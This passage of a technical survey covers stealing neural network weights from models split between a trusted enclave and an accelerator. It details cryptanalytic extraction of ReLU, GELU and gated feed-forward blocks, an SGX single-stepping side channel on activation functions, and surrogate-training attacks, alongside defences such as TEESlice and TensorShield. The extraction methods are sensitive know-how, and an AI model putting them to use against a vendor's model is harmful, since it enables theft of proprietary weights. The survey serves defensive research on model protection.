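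All of these attacks require the attacker to know how many layers and neurons the network has. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption*, removed that requirement for fully connected ReLU networks. They guess the width of a hidden layer, starting at one neuron and adding one at a time. If the guess is too high, some of the recovered neurons are artefacts, and the next layer's weights for them come out as zero. The attacker uses the number of zeros to work out how far the guess overshot.

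A shielded block with one hidden layer is simpler because the attacker only has to add neurons until the linear fit from the previous example reproduces the outputs. Shen and colleagues use this test for the last hidden layer of every network. In one network with ten neurons in that layer, the fitting error was at least 0.0002 for every guess below ten and about $4\times10^{-13}$ at ten. A vendor therefore gains little from keeping the width of such a block secret. *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (2026) addresses unknown architectures for convolutional networks.

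However, the networks in these experiments are tiny. The largest that Shen and colleagues report in detail recognises handwritten digits and has two hidden layers of 64 neurons each and about 55,000 parameters. The faster of their two methods took about 8.4 million queries and 44 minutes to recover it. A single feed-forward block of LLaMA-3 8B has 14,336 hidden neurons. It also uses SiLU instead of ReLU, so it has no switching points to find.

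### Smooth activations and gated blocks

GELU and SiLU bend gradually, and an attacker can measure the bending instead. Let $w_j$ be a hidden neuron's row in $W_1$ and $v_j$ its column in $W_2$. For any combination $c$ of the outputs, the matrix of second derivatives is

$$\nabla^2(c\cdot y) = \sum_j (c\cdot v_j)\,\phi''(w_j\cdot x + b_j)\;w_jw_j^\top.$$

Changing $x$ or $c$ changes the coefficients but not the matrices $w_jw_j^\top$. The attacker estimates several weighted sums of these matrices from small changes to the input, then searches for one set of directions that fits all of them.

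Hasan and Vassilev tested this on small image classifiers whose feed-forward blocks have 64 inputs and 128 hidden neurons. They needed 8,193 queries, all around a single input, because one set of vector outputs provides every combination $c$. With GELU, 86.7 percent of the recovered directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.90 with the true ones, and with SiLU 91.1 percent did. After 12,000 more queries to fit the remaining weights, they put the copied block back into the classifier. Its predictions matched the original's on 92.81 percent of test images with GELU and 94.97 percent with SiLU. They didn't test whether using the recovered directions works better than training an imitation directly on the block's inputs and outputs.

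The number of queries grows with the square of the input size $d$, as $2d^2+1$. For 4,096 inputs, this is about 33.6 million queries per block before the attacker starts the much larger search for directions.

Most current language models use a gated feed-forward block, which has three weight matrices:

$$y = W_o\big(\sigma(W_gx)\odot(W_ux)\big).$$

Here $\sigma$ is SiLU or GELU, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The gate branch, $W_gx$, controls how much of the value branch, $W_ux$, gets through. Shi and Fu attack this block in three stages:

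1. They estimate second derivatives, as Hasan and Vassilev do, and search them for the direction of each neuron's gate weights.
2. They query the block at $x$ and at $-x$ and subtract one output from the other. The result doesn't depend on the signs of the gate weights, so they can fit everything else first. They use very small inputs, where the gate is almost a straight line, and very large ones, where it is almost fully open or closed. Comparing the two separates the size of the gate weights from the size of the others.
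3. They add the outputs at $x$ and $-x$. This sum is linear in the unknown signs, which they find with least squares.

Of these attacks, only this one was tested on blocks from released language models. The errors in the table are the median differences between the original output and the copy's, relative to the size of the original output.

| Model | Arithmetic | Part of the block recovered | Hidden neurons | Median error |
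|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, six layers | 64-bit | All 1,024 inputs, 128 outputs | 3,072 | Under 0.001% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 64-bit | 256 of 2,048 inputs, 128 outputs | 8,192 | 0.20% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 64-bit | All 1,152 inputs and outputs | 6,912 | 0.49% |
| Kshana-170M | 16-bit (FP16) | 192 inputs, 576 outputs | 1,536 | 0.87% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, one layer | 16-bit (BF16) | 192 of 1,024 inputs, 512 outputs | 3,072 | 4.63% |

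The last row is closest to how people run these models, and its copy is much less accurate. Only 2.19 percent of its weights match the originals exactly, and at least one neuron's gate direction is almost completely wrong. Shi and Fu measured the errors on random inputs and did not put the copies back into a language model. An error of nearly 5 percent in every block could add up to a much worse model, or a short round of training might repair the damage.

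### What the attacks need at an enclave boundary

None of this work proves that a linear, activation, linear block is hard to copy. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov mention worst-case networks that encode hard logic puzzles and would defeat an efficient attack, but a vendor can infer little from them about an ordinary trained network. An attacker who can choose the inputs and see precise outputs can copy small ReLU blocks. For large blocks running in low precision, the evidence for resistance is that the published attacks either haven't been tried or have recovered only part of the weights.

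The need for chosen inputs is probably the bigger obstacle. With a single linear layer, tampering with the block's inputs only saves the attacker effort, but the attacks on two-layer blocks depend on it. They change an input in steps as small as 0.003, and Shi and Fu also use inputs whose entries have a standard deviation of 30. A device's owner can supply such values if the enclave accepts whatever the accelerator returns. If the enclave runs Freivalds' test on the preceding offloaded layer, it accepts only the correct product, so the owner can influence the block only through the network's own input. In a language model that input is a sequence of whole tokens, which doesn't allow steps of 0.003. Normalisation inside the block would also limit the large inputs.

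An integrity check therefore matters more for a two-layer block than for a single layer. But it doesn't guarantee protection, because a patient attacker might find useful inputs among ordinary ones. A block at the start of an image classifier would also remain exposed, since the owner can freely choose its input.

Limiting the number of queries is less promising. Shi and Fu used between 9.9 and 28.5 million queries, which they estimate would take between 27 hours and 33 days at 10 to 100 milliseconds each. But a feed-forward block processes every token separately, so an attacker who can overwrite the values for a 128-token prompt gets 128 queries at once. At that rate, 28.5 million queries would require about 223,000 prompts.

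Rounding the outputs isn't a reliable defense either. Hasan and Vassilev found that rounding to four decimal places reduced the average similarity of the recovered directions from about 0.92 to 0.33. But when they made the steps 30 times larger, the real changes stood out from the rounding and the similarity returned to 0.92. Random noise of a similar size failed in the same way. Coarser rounding might work better, but it would also make the model less accurate.

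### Watching the activation function through memory pages

The argument for a two-layer block assumes that the hidden activation stays secret. Most papers on partitioning assume this too, by excluding side channels. Li and colleagues exclude them even though their attacker may control the operating system, and such an attacker can learn a lot from how an enclave computes its activation function.

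Spielman, Oswald and colleagues demonstrated this on Intel SGX in *Activation Functions Considered Harmful*. They used SGX-Step, a tool that lets the operating system interrupt an enclave after every instruction. The operating system can't read the enclave's memory, but it can see which 4-kilobyte pages the enclave touches. An attacker who controls the operating system can count the instructions executed on each page and tell which path the code took.

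Many activation functions call the exponential function, and SGX's version takes different paths for different inputs. For inputs above 88.72168, the result is too large to store, so the function stops after 17 instructions. It stops after 18 for very negative inputs and runs longer for ordinary ones. An attacker who counts the instructions can tell which range the hidden value was in.

The attacker then adjusts one input by binary search until the hidden value sits on the border between two ranges. At that point

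$$w\cdot x + b = 88.72168,$$

which is a linear equation for the neuron's weights and bias. If there were only one weight and no bias, and an input of 3.2164 reached the border, the weight would be $88.72168/3.2164 \approx 27.58$. A neuron with 11 inputs needs 12 such equations.

Spielman and colleagues attacked a network that predicts insurance costs from 11 inputs. Its first layer has 100 neurons with an exponential activation, so it has 1,200 parameters. With 20 search steps per equation, or about 24,000 runs plus some calibration, the average error was below 1 percent. With 55 steps, it was about 0.04 percent, though a few parameters had much larger errors.

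They also attacked a network trained to multiply two numbers, with sigmoid layers of four and eight neurons. Here the leak was in TensorFlow Lite's sigmoid code, which skips the full calculation for inputs above about 16.6 and handles those below −9 separately. They recovered the first layer but not the second. A sigmoid's output is always between 0 and 1, so they had little control over the inputs to the deeper neurons. They found 35 border points for one neuron with only five unknowns, but couldn't determine the signs needed to solve for them.

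A partitioned network could be easier to attack in this respect because every shielded block takes its input from outside. An attacker who can overwrite that input can treat the block's first linear layer like the first layer of a network. Once they have $W_1$ and $b_1$, they can compute the hidden activation, which is the input to the second linear layer. They then know that layer's inputs and outputs and can solve linear equations for $W_2$. Nobody appears to have run this combined attack, but each half has worked separately.

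Whether a given activation function leaks depends on the software. Spielman and colleagues examined several libraries for paths that depend on the input:

| Library | ReLU | Exponential | Sigmoid | Softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TensorFlow Lite Micro in SGX, no compiler optimisation | Leaks | Leaks | Leaks | Leaks |
| TensorFlow Lite Micro in SGX, default optimisation | No leak found | Leaks | Leaks | Leaks |
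| TensorFlow Lite | No leak found | Leaks | No leak found | No leak found |
| TensorFlow on a CPU | No leak found | No leak found | No leak found | No leak found |
| PyTorch | No leak found | Not applicable | Leaks | Depends on the processor |

The difference between the first two rows comes from the compiler. Without optimisation, ReLU takes different paths for positive and non-positive values, which would show the attacker each neuron's switching point directly. With the default setting, the compiler happens to produce code with a single path. PyTorch's softmax is safe only if the processor reports that it supports certain vector instructions, and in SGX a malicious operating system can falsify that report. The survey doesn't cover SiLU, which multiplies its input by a sigmoid and could have the same problem.

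The most direct remedy is to write activation functions that execute the same instructions and access the same memory for every input, as cryptographic libraries do. Normalising or quantising the inputs would make the fast search harder, because the attacker could no longer send huge values. But a slower search could still find the exponential function's other borders, which lie between about −1.04 and 1.04. Intel's AEX-Notify, an optional feature of recent processors, stops an attacker from interrupting the enclave after every instruction but doesn't hide which pages the enclave accesses.

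Other researchers have shown similar single-stepping of whole virtual machines on AMD's and Intel's enclaves. Spielman and colleagues did not test Arm TrustZone. They also warn that single-path code may not be enough, because some processors take longer to process certain floating-point numbers. They leave measuring that leak to future work.

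## How much of a network must be shielded: evidence from model-stealing tests

A shielded block protects only the weights inside it. Even if an attacker cannot solve for those weights, they still have every layer outside the enclave and may be able to build a working copy of the network with a replacement block that works well enough with the exposed layers.

### Filling the gaps from a public model

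Zhang and colleagues tested this attack on partitioned networks. Their attacker copies the exposed weights into a public model, keeps the public model's weights for the shielded layers, and trains the result on a few hundred of the protected model's outputs.

Suppose the enclave in the four-layer example shields Conv2 and ReLU2. The surrogate then starts with the vendor's $W_1$ and the public ancestor's $W_2$. Both of the vendor's matrices came from that ancestor, so the mixed layers should still fit together fairly well, and training only has to make up for what fine-tuning changed in $W_2$. The final classification layer is usually an exception, because the vendor replaces it to fit new labels and the ancestor has no equivalent layer.

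In the black-box baseline, the attacker has the same public model and the same number of answers, but none of the vendor's weights, so any extra accuracy against a partition comes from the exposed weights. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (2025), a review of how researchers test model stealing, cites evidence that starting from a pretrained model, as this attacker does, can give a significant advantage. It recommends that researchers state whether their attacker has a pretrained model. According to Zhang and colleagues, the attackers in the original tests of two partitioning schemes, DarkneTZ and Magnitude, did not.

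Zhang and colleagues assume that the protected model returns only its predicted label, not its probabilities. They checked 24 popular Android apps covering eight tasks, such as face recognition and text scanning, and all returned only labels.

### Five placements compared

The benchmark covers one published design from each of five groups. DarkneTZ shields the last layers because its designers found that these reveal the most about whether a particular example was in the training data. Serdab, which was meant to hide a user's input from a cloud server, shields the first layers, after which the values no longer look much like the original image. Magnitude targets model theft more directly. It puts the largest weights in the enclave because adding noise to a few weights can ruin a model. The other two designs, SOTER and ShadowNet, also disguise the weights they offload.

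Zhang and colleagues attacked three image classifiers, AlexNet, ResNet18 and VGG16, each trained on four datasets. CIFAR-10 and STL-10 have ten classes of objects or animals, CIFAR-100 has a hundred classes, and UTKFace contains faces labelled with one of four races. Limiting queries to 1 percent of the training data allows fewer than 200 queries for UTKFace.

For each of the 12 combinations, they divided the surrogate's accuracy by the black-box surrogate's accuracy, then averaged the ratios. Li and colleagues later added two larger networks, ResNet34 and VGG19, for a total of 20 combinations:

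| Design | Inside the enclave | Average ratio, 12 combinations | Average ratio, 20 combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | Nothing | 4.28 | 4.57 |
| DarkneTZ | Last classification layer | 3.92 | 4.27 |
| Serdab | First four layers | 4.03 | 4.10 |
| Magnitude | Largest 1% of weights, ReLU layers | 3.91 | 3.85 |
| SOTER | Random 20% of layers | 3.76 | 4.20 |
| ShadowNet | ReLU layers | 4.28 | 4.56 |
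| Black-box baseline | Whole network | 1.00 | 1.00 |

All five designs are much closer to no protection than to full shielding. The order among them means less, since SOTER had the lowest average in the original 12 combinations, but adding the two extra networks raised its average above those of Serdab and Magnitude. ShadowNet did worst because the attackers could use the public model to undo its disguise and then copy nearly all of its weights.

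On CIFAR-10, the unprotected AlexNet model scored 83.72 percent, 3.43 times the black-box surrogate's 24.38 percent. The surrogate scored 83.57 percent against ShadowNet, 77.15 percent against DarkneTZ, 76.90 percent against SOTER, 65.97 percent against Magnitude and 63.58 percent against Serdab. Serdab protected this model best, but the exposed weights still raised the surrogate's score by about two thirds of the difference between the black-box surrogate and the original.

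The ratios also depend heavily on how weak the black-box attacker is. For VGG16 on CIFAR-10, the unprotected model scored 92.95 percent and the black-box surrogate scored 14.62 percent, a ratio of 6.4. Guessing among the ten classes would give 10 percent. On UTKFace, the same network's ratio is only 2.0 because the black-box surrogate scored 45.46 percent.

A stronger black-box attacker would therefore make all five designs look better in the table, even though the exposed weights would be just as useful to an attacker. The surrogates' plain accuracies are stronger evidence. For VGG16 on CIFAR-10, they ranged from 81.52 to 91.34 percent across the five designs. A 2026 review by Tsiatsikas and colleagues still cites the benchmark on the limits of partial shielding, though the benchmark tested these placements only on image classifiers, not language models.

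### Working copies, not exact weights

These tests measure whether the attacker gets a useful copy. Besides accuracy, Zhang and colleagues report fidelity, the share of test images on which the copy and the original give the same answer, right or wrong. For AlexNet on CIFAR-10, fidelity was 83.62 percent against DarkneTZ and 24.81 percent for the black-box surrogate.

Neither number measures how close the attacker came to the vendor's shielded weights. The VGG16 surrogate that scored 91.34 percent against Serdab started with public weights in its first four layers, and those layers might still be quite different from the vendor's.

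An inexact copy can also be enough for other attacks. Zhang and colleagues used the surrogates to make adversarial images, which contain small changes meant to cause a wrong answer. Of the images made with the AlexNet surrogate built against DarkneTZ, 99.08 percent also fooled the original model, compared with 10 percent for the black-box surrogate.

A low surrogate score is weaker evidence than a high one, because a better attacker might still succeed. Zhou and colleagues call their own disguise's good result "empirical and attack-specific", and the same applies to any partition that does well in these tests. Average accuracy can also miss a partial theft. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* describes attackers who copy a classifier's behaviour on only some classes, which takes less effort than copying all of it.

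### Looking for the smallest sufficient shield

The designs might have failed simply because they shielded too little. Zhang and colleagues therefore enlarged each shield step by step and repeated the attack. Let $A(C)$ be the surrogate's accuracy against a shield $C$, $A_{\text{black}}$ the black-box surrogate's accuracy, and $F(C)$ the share of the network's multiplications and additions that run in the enclave. They looked for

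$$C^* = \arg\min_C F(C)\quad\text{such that}\quad |A(C)-A_{\text{black}}|<\Delta,$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference in accuracy that the vendor will tolerate.

When they shielded the last layers, as DarkneTZ does, this share of the arithmetic had to run inside the enclave:

| Network | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | STL-10 | UTKFace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 100% | 100% | 39.44% | 39.44% |
| ResNet18 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 37.46% |
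| VGG16 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 69.23% |
| ResNet34 | 80.01% | 100% | 100% | 37.47% |
| VGG19 | 75.79% | 100% | 100% | 75.79% |

All of AlexNet had to be shielded for CIFAR-10, but only 39.44 percent of it for STL-10, which also has ten classes.

The other ways of choosing what to shield did no better on the original three networks. The smallest sufficient shield averaged 82.13 percent of the arithmetic when shielding the last layers, 90.60 percent for the largest weights, 94.88 percent for the first layers and 95.42 percent for random layers. In 35 of the 48 cases, it was the whole network. Some of these cases might have needed slightly less, because the tests increased the shield in coarse steps. For the largest weights, the last step went from 90 percent of the weights to all of them.

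Shields this large remove most of the speed gained by offloading. Zhang and colleagues estimate that computation runs about 30 times slower in an enclave than on a GPU. At that speed, a network with 82 percent of its arithmetic in the enclave would run only about 1.2 times as fast as a fully shielded one, even if moving data in and out took no time.

### Why no fixed rule emerged

The smallest sufficient shield changed with the dataset, and results for one network didn't carry over to a larger one of the same family, so a vendor can't rely on a simple rule such as shielding the last third of any network. With the largest weights shielded, ResNet34 needed 5.22 percent of its arithmetic in the enclave for UTKFace, 20.35 percent for CIFAR-10 and 100 percent for STL-10. ResNet18 needed 61.48 percent for UTKFace and 100 percent for the other two.

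Zhang and colleagues trace the problem to the order in which vendors work. A vendor first fine-tunes the whole network on private data and only then decides which parts to hide. By that point, every layer may contain something learned from the private data. (Their own design, TEESlice, reverses the order.)

How much a layer matters to an attacker probably depends on how far fine-tuning moved it from the original public model, and on how easily the attacker can make up the difference with a few hundred labels. Neither can be predicted from the layer's position or the size of its weights. Zhang and colleagues could find the smallest sufficient shield only by running the attack, so a vendor would have to repeat the search for each model, and the result would hold only for the attacker and query budget used.

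Which layers to shield also depends on the threat. Zhang and colleagues ran the same search for membership inference, in which an attacker tries to tell whether a given example was in the training data. Against this attack, shielding the last layers was enough, which put an average of 16.51 percent of the arithmetic in the enclave. DarkneTZ's choice of layers made sense for the problem its designers were studying, but it doesn't stop someone from copying the model.

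### Retraining a missing last layer

An attacker can replace a missing last layer even without a public model from which the network was derived. In *MirrorNet*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2023) trained LeNet-5, a small classifier, on CIFAR-10 and removed its final dense layer, as if an enclave had hidden it. They replaced it with a layer of random weights and retrained the network on 1 percent of the dataset. The copy matched the original's accuracy within 20 passes over that data.

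This works because the earlier layers are exact copies of the vendor's. They already turn each image into features that separate the classes well, so the attacker only has to learn how to combine those features into an answer, which takes far fewer examples than learning the features.

The original network's accuracy was only 62.8 percent, so it was not a hard target, and the test covers only one small network with one missing layer. But in the benchmark, DarkneTZ shields only the last classification layer, and the surrogates built against it were nearly as accurate as the originals on several larger networks. For VGG16 on STL-10, the surrogate scored 89.17 percent and the original 90.03 percent.

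MirrorNet's remedy is a small companion network inside the enclave, trained to correct the answers of a deliberately poor network outside it. For the classifier VGG-7, the exposed network scores 73.3 percent alone and 91.9 percent with its companion. Liu, Luo and colleagues argue that an attacker would have to retrain the exposed network from scratch, but they report no attempt to retrain it as they had retrained LeNet-5. An attacker who starts from 73.3 percent might need little retraining to approach 91.9 percent.

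### Choosing what to shield by simulating the thief

If no fixed rule works, a vendor can search for the important parts of each model separately. Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *TensorShield*, do this for individual tensors, which here means the weights of single linear layers. They give tensor $k$ the score

$$I_k = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_i}\,\Delta w_i\right)\times\Big(1-\cos\big(f(M^k_{\text{vic}}),\,f(M^k_{\text{pub}})\big)\Big).$$

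Apart from its sign, the sum estimates how much the tensor's latest updates $\Delta w_i$ reduced the training loss $L$. Dividing by the number of weights, $n$, stops large tensors from scoring highly just because of their size.

The cosine compares the vendor's model with the public one. The function $f$ is Grad-CAM, which produces a heat map of the parts of an image that influenced a decision. If a tensor's heat map hardly changed during fine-tuning, an attacker can probably use the public version instead, so the tensor gets a low score. For example, if two tensors contributed equally to training but have cosines of 0.95 and 0.30, their second factors are 0.05 and 0.70, so the tensor whose heat map changed more scores 14 times as high.

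TensorShield ranks the tensors and shields them in order, starting with the highest-ranked, until a simulated attack does at most one percentage point better than it would against full shielding. The simulation follows the same steps as the attack by Zhang and colleagues. Fully training a surrogate model takes about 100 passes over the data, so TensorShield compares how quickly the surrogate's errors fall early in training with how quickly they fall under full shielding. This reduces the average to 10.9 passes. TensorShield then tries to shrink the shielded portion.

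Across four networks and four datasets, surrogate models stolen from networks protected by TensorShield were on average 1.03 times as accurate as the black-box baseline. For ResNet18 on CIFAR-100, TensorShield provided this protection by shielding about 8 percent of the weights. Shielding the last four layers covered more than 85 percent of the weights but failed to protect the model. The tensors TensorShield selected were spread across early and late layers.

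Smaller shields also make the model faster. On a Hikey960, a development board with a phone processor, ResNet18 processed one CIFAR-100 image in 0.124 seconds with TensorShield and 0.299 seconds with all the weights in the enclave. On the larger images of Tiny-ImageNet, the times were 0.863 and 3.821 seconds, respectively. The vendor has to run the tensor search once for each model and measure the hardware once for each type of device. The hardware measurement took 23 minutes on the Hikey960.

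TensorShield chooses which tensors to shield by simulating Knockoff Nets, a standard model-stealing attack, and Sun, Jiang and colleagues then test the result against the same kind of attack. This overlap partly explains the good scores, which show that the search works as designed but don't measure how well the shield would resist an attacker with more queries or a different approach.

### What the simulated thieves ignored

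The attackers in both the benchmark and the TensorShield tests used exposed weights and predicted labels. They didn't use the values that cross the enclave boundary to solve for shielded layers or to train a replacement. Li and colleagues warn that if those values are in plaintext, an attacker can train a replacement for a longer block on the block's own outputs instead of the final labels.

This makes little difference for DarkneTZ, because the shielded last layers release only a label and the attacker can already compute their input from the exposed layers before them. It could matter a lot for Serdab, because the device's owner chooses the image and can read the values that leave the fourth layer. A label from ten classes carries at most 3.3 bits of information, while a layer's output usually contains thousands of numbers. An attacker who trained on those numbers would probably do better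 than the benchmark's attackers did.

TensorShield may be more exposed because it saves time by masking only the boundary values that would help with membership inference, which leaves many unmasked. For ResNet18 on CIFAR-100, it runs the selected tensors inside the enclave and masks no boundary values. If one of these tensors sits alone between exposed layers, the attacker can record its inputs and outputs and solve for its weights.

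For instance, each filter in a 3×3 convolution with 256 input channels has 2,304 weights and a bias. If the output is 8×8, each image gives 64 equations per filter, so 37 sufficiently varied images are enough in principle to solve for them, and the simulated thief was allowed about 500 queries. Solving would be harder where several selected tensors form one block with activation functions between them.

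On larger images, TensorShield sometimes disguises a selected tensor and runs it on the GPU. This also leaves the gap open if the enclave then releases the activation's output in plaintext. Sun, Jiang and colleagues don't report testing an attacker who uses boundary values in this way.

Masking every boundary would block the attack, but it would reduce the speed that makes TensorShield attractive. For ResNet18 on STL-10, masking the values of just the last two tensors takes 0.228 of the 0.628 seconds needed for each image.

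## Training small secret layers to sit in the enclave with the activations

TensorShield and the five benchmarked designs all divide a model after fine-tuning. In TEESlice, the design by Zhang and colleagues, the vendor decides before training where the private weights will go. The public ancestor stays on the accelerator unchanged, and training on the vendor's data changes only small extra layers kept inside the enclave.

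### Building the slices

TEESlice calls the public network the backbone and the extra layers slices. A slice takes the output of one backbone layer, transforms it with its own weights and adds the result to the input of a later layer. Each slice is 18 times smaller than the backbone layer it connects to, so a convolution with 589,824 weights would get slices of about 32,768 weights each. The idea comes from NetTailor, a method for adapting a pretrained network to a new task. NetTailor did not use an enclave, and it produced too many slices to fit in one.

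The vendor builds the model in five steps:

1. Take a public pretrained network and keep its weights fixed. Zhang and colleagues used the image classifier ResNet18 throughout.
2. Add a slice between every pair of layers that are less than three layers apart. Each slice has an importance factor $\alpha$ that multiplies its output.
3. Train the slices and their factors on the private data, with a penalty for complexity as well as for errors.
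4. Remove every slice whose factor is below 0.05.
5. Compare the accuracy with that of an ordinary fine-tuned model. If the loss is under 1 percent, save the network, remove the few slices with the smallest factors and retrain. Otherwise, just retrain. Repeat for a fixed number of rounds.

Pruning can't expose any private weights, because they are all in the enclave however many slices remain. The vendor therefore only has to balance accuracy against speed, whereas earlier designs require it to simulate a theft for each candidate shield. Training took about as long as ordinary fine-tuning, but the vendor also needs the ordinary model's accuracy as a target.

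An earlier design, eNNclave, also kept a public backbone outside the enclave but put only the final layer inside. Zhang and colleagues found that it reduced accuracy by 34 percent on average. Slices avoid most of this loss, probably because they can correct values in the middle of the network.

### The path of one input

When the model runs, the enclave holds the slices and the activation functions, and the accelerator holds the backbone's linear layers. If each slice is a single matrix, the values $z_i$ that leave layer $i$ are roughly

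$$z_i = \phi(W_i z_{i-1}) + \sum_p \alpha_p^i A_p^i z_p,$$

where $W_i$ is a public weight matrix, $\phi$ is the activation function and $A_p^i$ is the secret slice that runs from layer $p$ to layer $i$. The accelerator computes only the product with $W_i$, and it works on masked values.

Suppose the enclave holds the value 4, the public weight is 2 and the slice's secret weight is 3. The enclave masks the 4 and sends it to the accelerator, then removes the mask from the result to get the true product, 8. The activation function, a ReLU, leaves 8 unchanged. The slice computes $3\times4=12$, so the next layer's input is $8+12=20$. The enclave adds a new mask to the 20 before sending it out.

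The device's owner sees only masked versions of 4 and 20. The enclave repeats the procedure at each layer, then releases only the predicted label.

TEESlice rounds each input to 8 bits before masking it. The masking needs a prime larger than the range of the layer's outputs, as in Slalom, because a single product of two 8-bit numbers can reach 65,025. Zhang and colleagues say that any prime above $2^8$ is enough, but that covers only the range of the input.

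### Why the offloaded weights gain the attacker little

Anyone can download the backbone. The black-box attacker in the benchmark already has this public ancestor, so reading the same weights from the accelerator's memory reveals nothing new.

The boundary values don't give an attacker any more information either, as long as the masks are fresh and uniform. Every vector the enclave sends out is then a list of random numbers, and every reply is that list multiplied by a public matrix. An attacker could produce an equivalent record without the device by drawing random vectors and multiplying them by the downloaded weights, so passive recording can't reveal the slices. The masks must be fresh because, as Saini and colleagues showed, an attacker can cancel masks that the enclave builds from a small stored pool.

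This returns the vendor to the setting Slalom was designed for, where the weights are public and only the values need hiding. TEESlice doesn't rely on disguised weights, so ArrowMatch and its successors have no disguise to undo. The more efficient masks of Merbaum and colleagues, whose main version assumes public weights, would also suit TEESlice if the enclave had enough memory.

The owner does learn which backbone the vendor used and can probably work out where the slices are. Knowing the layout gave no consistent advantage when Zhang and colleagues compared an attacker who knows the slices' positions and structure with one who knows only the backbone. For VGG16 on CIFAR-10, the first attacker's surrogate scored 30.87 percent and the second's scored 25.65 percent. On CIFAR-100, the first scored 9.78 percent and the second 18.44 percent.

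The owner could also tamper with the values that the accelerator returns. If the owner adds 5 to one of them, the enclave removes the mask as usual and the result is 5 too high. The owner could use this to make chosen changes in the middle of the network and see how the label changes, which a black-box attacker can't do. TEESlice uses Freivalds' test to catch such tampering, but Zhang and colleagues describe running it "periodically", which could leave gaps. Their model-stealing experiments don't include an attacker who exploits such gaps.

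### Without the masks

The slices alone do not stop the owner from solving linear equations to recover the secret weights. If the enclave in the example sent its values unmasked, the owner would see 4 and 20. The owner knows the public weight is 2, so they could subtract $2\times4=8$ from 20 to get 12, then divide by 4 to get the secret weight, 3.

Recovering a full-sized slice takes more input-output pairs, but the method is the same. The owner runs the public layer outside the enclave and subtracts its contribution, which leaves the slice's output. When several slices feed the same layer, the owner joins their inputs into one long vector and solves for all the slices together. Pruning slices makes this easier because it leaves fewer unknowns. If the enclave applied a ReLU after adding the slices' outputs, the owner would use only the positive values.

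Putting the private layers beside the activation functions isn't enough without masks that hide the slices' outputs. The masks make all the enclave's layers behave like one long shielded block whose only readable output is the label.

### Results on image classifiers

Zhang and colleagues attacked TEESlice in the same way they had attacked the five earlier designs. On average, the surrogates were 1.23 times as accurate as the black-box baseline, compared with 3.76 to 4.28 times for the earlier designs. With the two larger networks that Li and colleagues added, the figure for TEESlice was 1.32.

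These are the results for the two CIFAR datasets. The last column is the slices' share of the network's arithmetic.

| Network and dataset | Original accuracy | TEESlice accuracy | Surrogate against TEESlice | Black-box surrogate | Arithmetic in slices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 83.71% | 86.37% | 19.04% | 24.38% | 12.48% |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-100 | 56.46% | 61.96% | 8.27% | 10.68% | 12.48% |
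| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 95.47% | 93.65% | 31.40% | 19.88% | 3.80% |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-100 | 79.94% | 76.79% | 10.90% | 15.41% | 5.33% |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 91.62% | 93.06% | 30.87% | 14.62% | 0.34% |
| VGG16, CIFAR-100 | 73.03% | 73.11% | 9.78% | 10.93% | 0.47% |

If the accelerator reveals nothing useful, the surrogate should be about as accurate as the black-box baseline, but it was more accurate in 8 of the original 12 cases, and twice as accurate for VGG16 on CIFAR-10. Leaked weights are unlikely to explain the difference. Every TEESlice model uses a ResNet18 backbone, whatever network it replaces, so the two attackers in the VGG16 case trained different architectures. When the attacker on TEESlice also used VGG16, the surrogate's accuracy fell from 30.87 to 20.69 percent. Some of the remaining gap may be noise from training on fewer than 500 labels.

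Zhang and colleagues varied the number of queries from 50 to 30,000 on CIFAR-100 and found no statistically significant difference between TEESlice and full shielding. Their membership inference attack did no better than random guessing in any of the 12 cases.

The slices averaged 4.95 percent of the arithmetic in the 12 cases and 3.44 percent in all 20. Zhang and colleagues describe this as less than a tenth of what earlier designs need for the same protection. The difference is larger for model theft alone, where the best earlier placement needed 82.13 percent.

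These percentages appear to count the enclave's work on the slices but not on the activation functions, because VGG16's 0.34 percent is less than the roughly 1.5 percent that its activation functions would take. They also exclude the correction terms for the backbone, which the vendor or the enclave has to prepare in advance.

Accuracy fell by only 0.34 percent on average, excluding AlexNet, which gained from a larger backbone. But on CIFAR-100, ResNet18 lost 3.15 percentage points and ResNet34 lost 4.47, both well over the 1 percent that the pruning rule was meant to allow. A vendor with a hard task and a strong original model may have to choose a larger backbone or keep more slices.

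### Low-rank adapters

Language models already have a standard way to learn a new task without changing the original weights. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) keeps a weight matrix $W$ fixed and trains a small correction, called an adapter:

$$y = Wx + B(Ax).$$

The matrix $A$ shrinks the input to a few numbers, and $B$ expands them to full size. For a $768 \times 768$ matrix $W$ and an adapter of rank 4, $A$ and $B$ have 6,144 weights in total, compared with 589,824 in $W$. The arithmetic is the same as for the low-rank masks used to disguise weights, but here the low-rank part is the vendor's secret and $W$ is public.

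Li and colleagues treat each adapter as a slice. They rank the adapters by the total size of their weights and prune the smallest first, because the importance factors are hard to train in a language model. They tested this on four Vision Transformers, image classifiers with the same basic structure as language models. The remaining adapters accounted for an average of 0.089 percent of the arithmetic, and the relative loss of accuracy averaged 0.235 percent. The largest drop in accuracy was from 92.28 to 91.50 percent.

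They report no theft attempts on these four models, but they did attack a TEESlice version of BART, an older language model, on three text-classification tasks. The surrogates averaged 55.49 percent, compared with 56.05 percent for the black-box baseline and 81.46 percent for the unprotected model. The protection seems to extend to text, but neither experiment used the kind of model that now runs chatbots.

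Attention is harder to offload than an ordinary linear layer. A mask works when the other side of the multiplication is a fixed weight matrix, but attention multiplies queries by keys, and both depend on the input. Masking a query $q$ with $r$ and a key $k$ with $s$ gives

$$(q+r)\cdot(k+s) = q\cdot k + q\cdot s + r\cdot k + r\cdot s.$$

The enclave can prepare only $r\cdot s$ in advance. Computing either of the two middle terms takes as much work as computing $q\cdot k$ itself, so offloading doesn't reduce the enclave's work.

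Li and colleagues propose replacing some attention modules with "linear attention", which multiplies the queries and keys by a weight matrix instead of by each other. This can be masked in the usual way but is less accurate. During training, each module mixes both versions:

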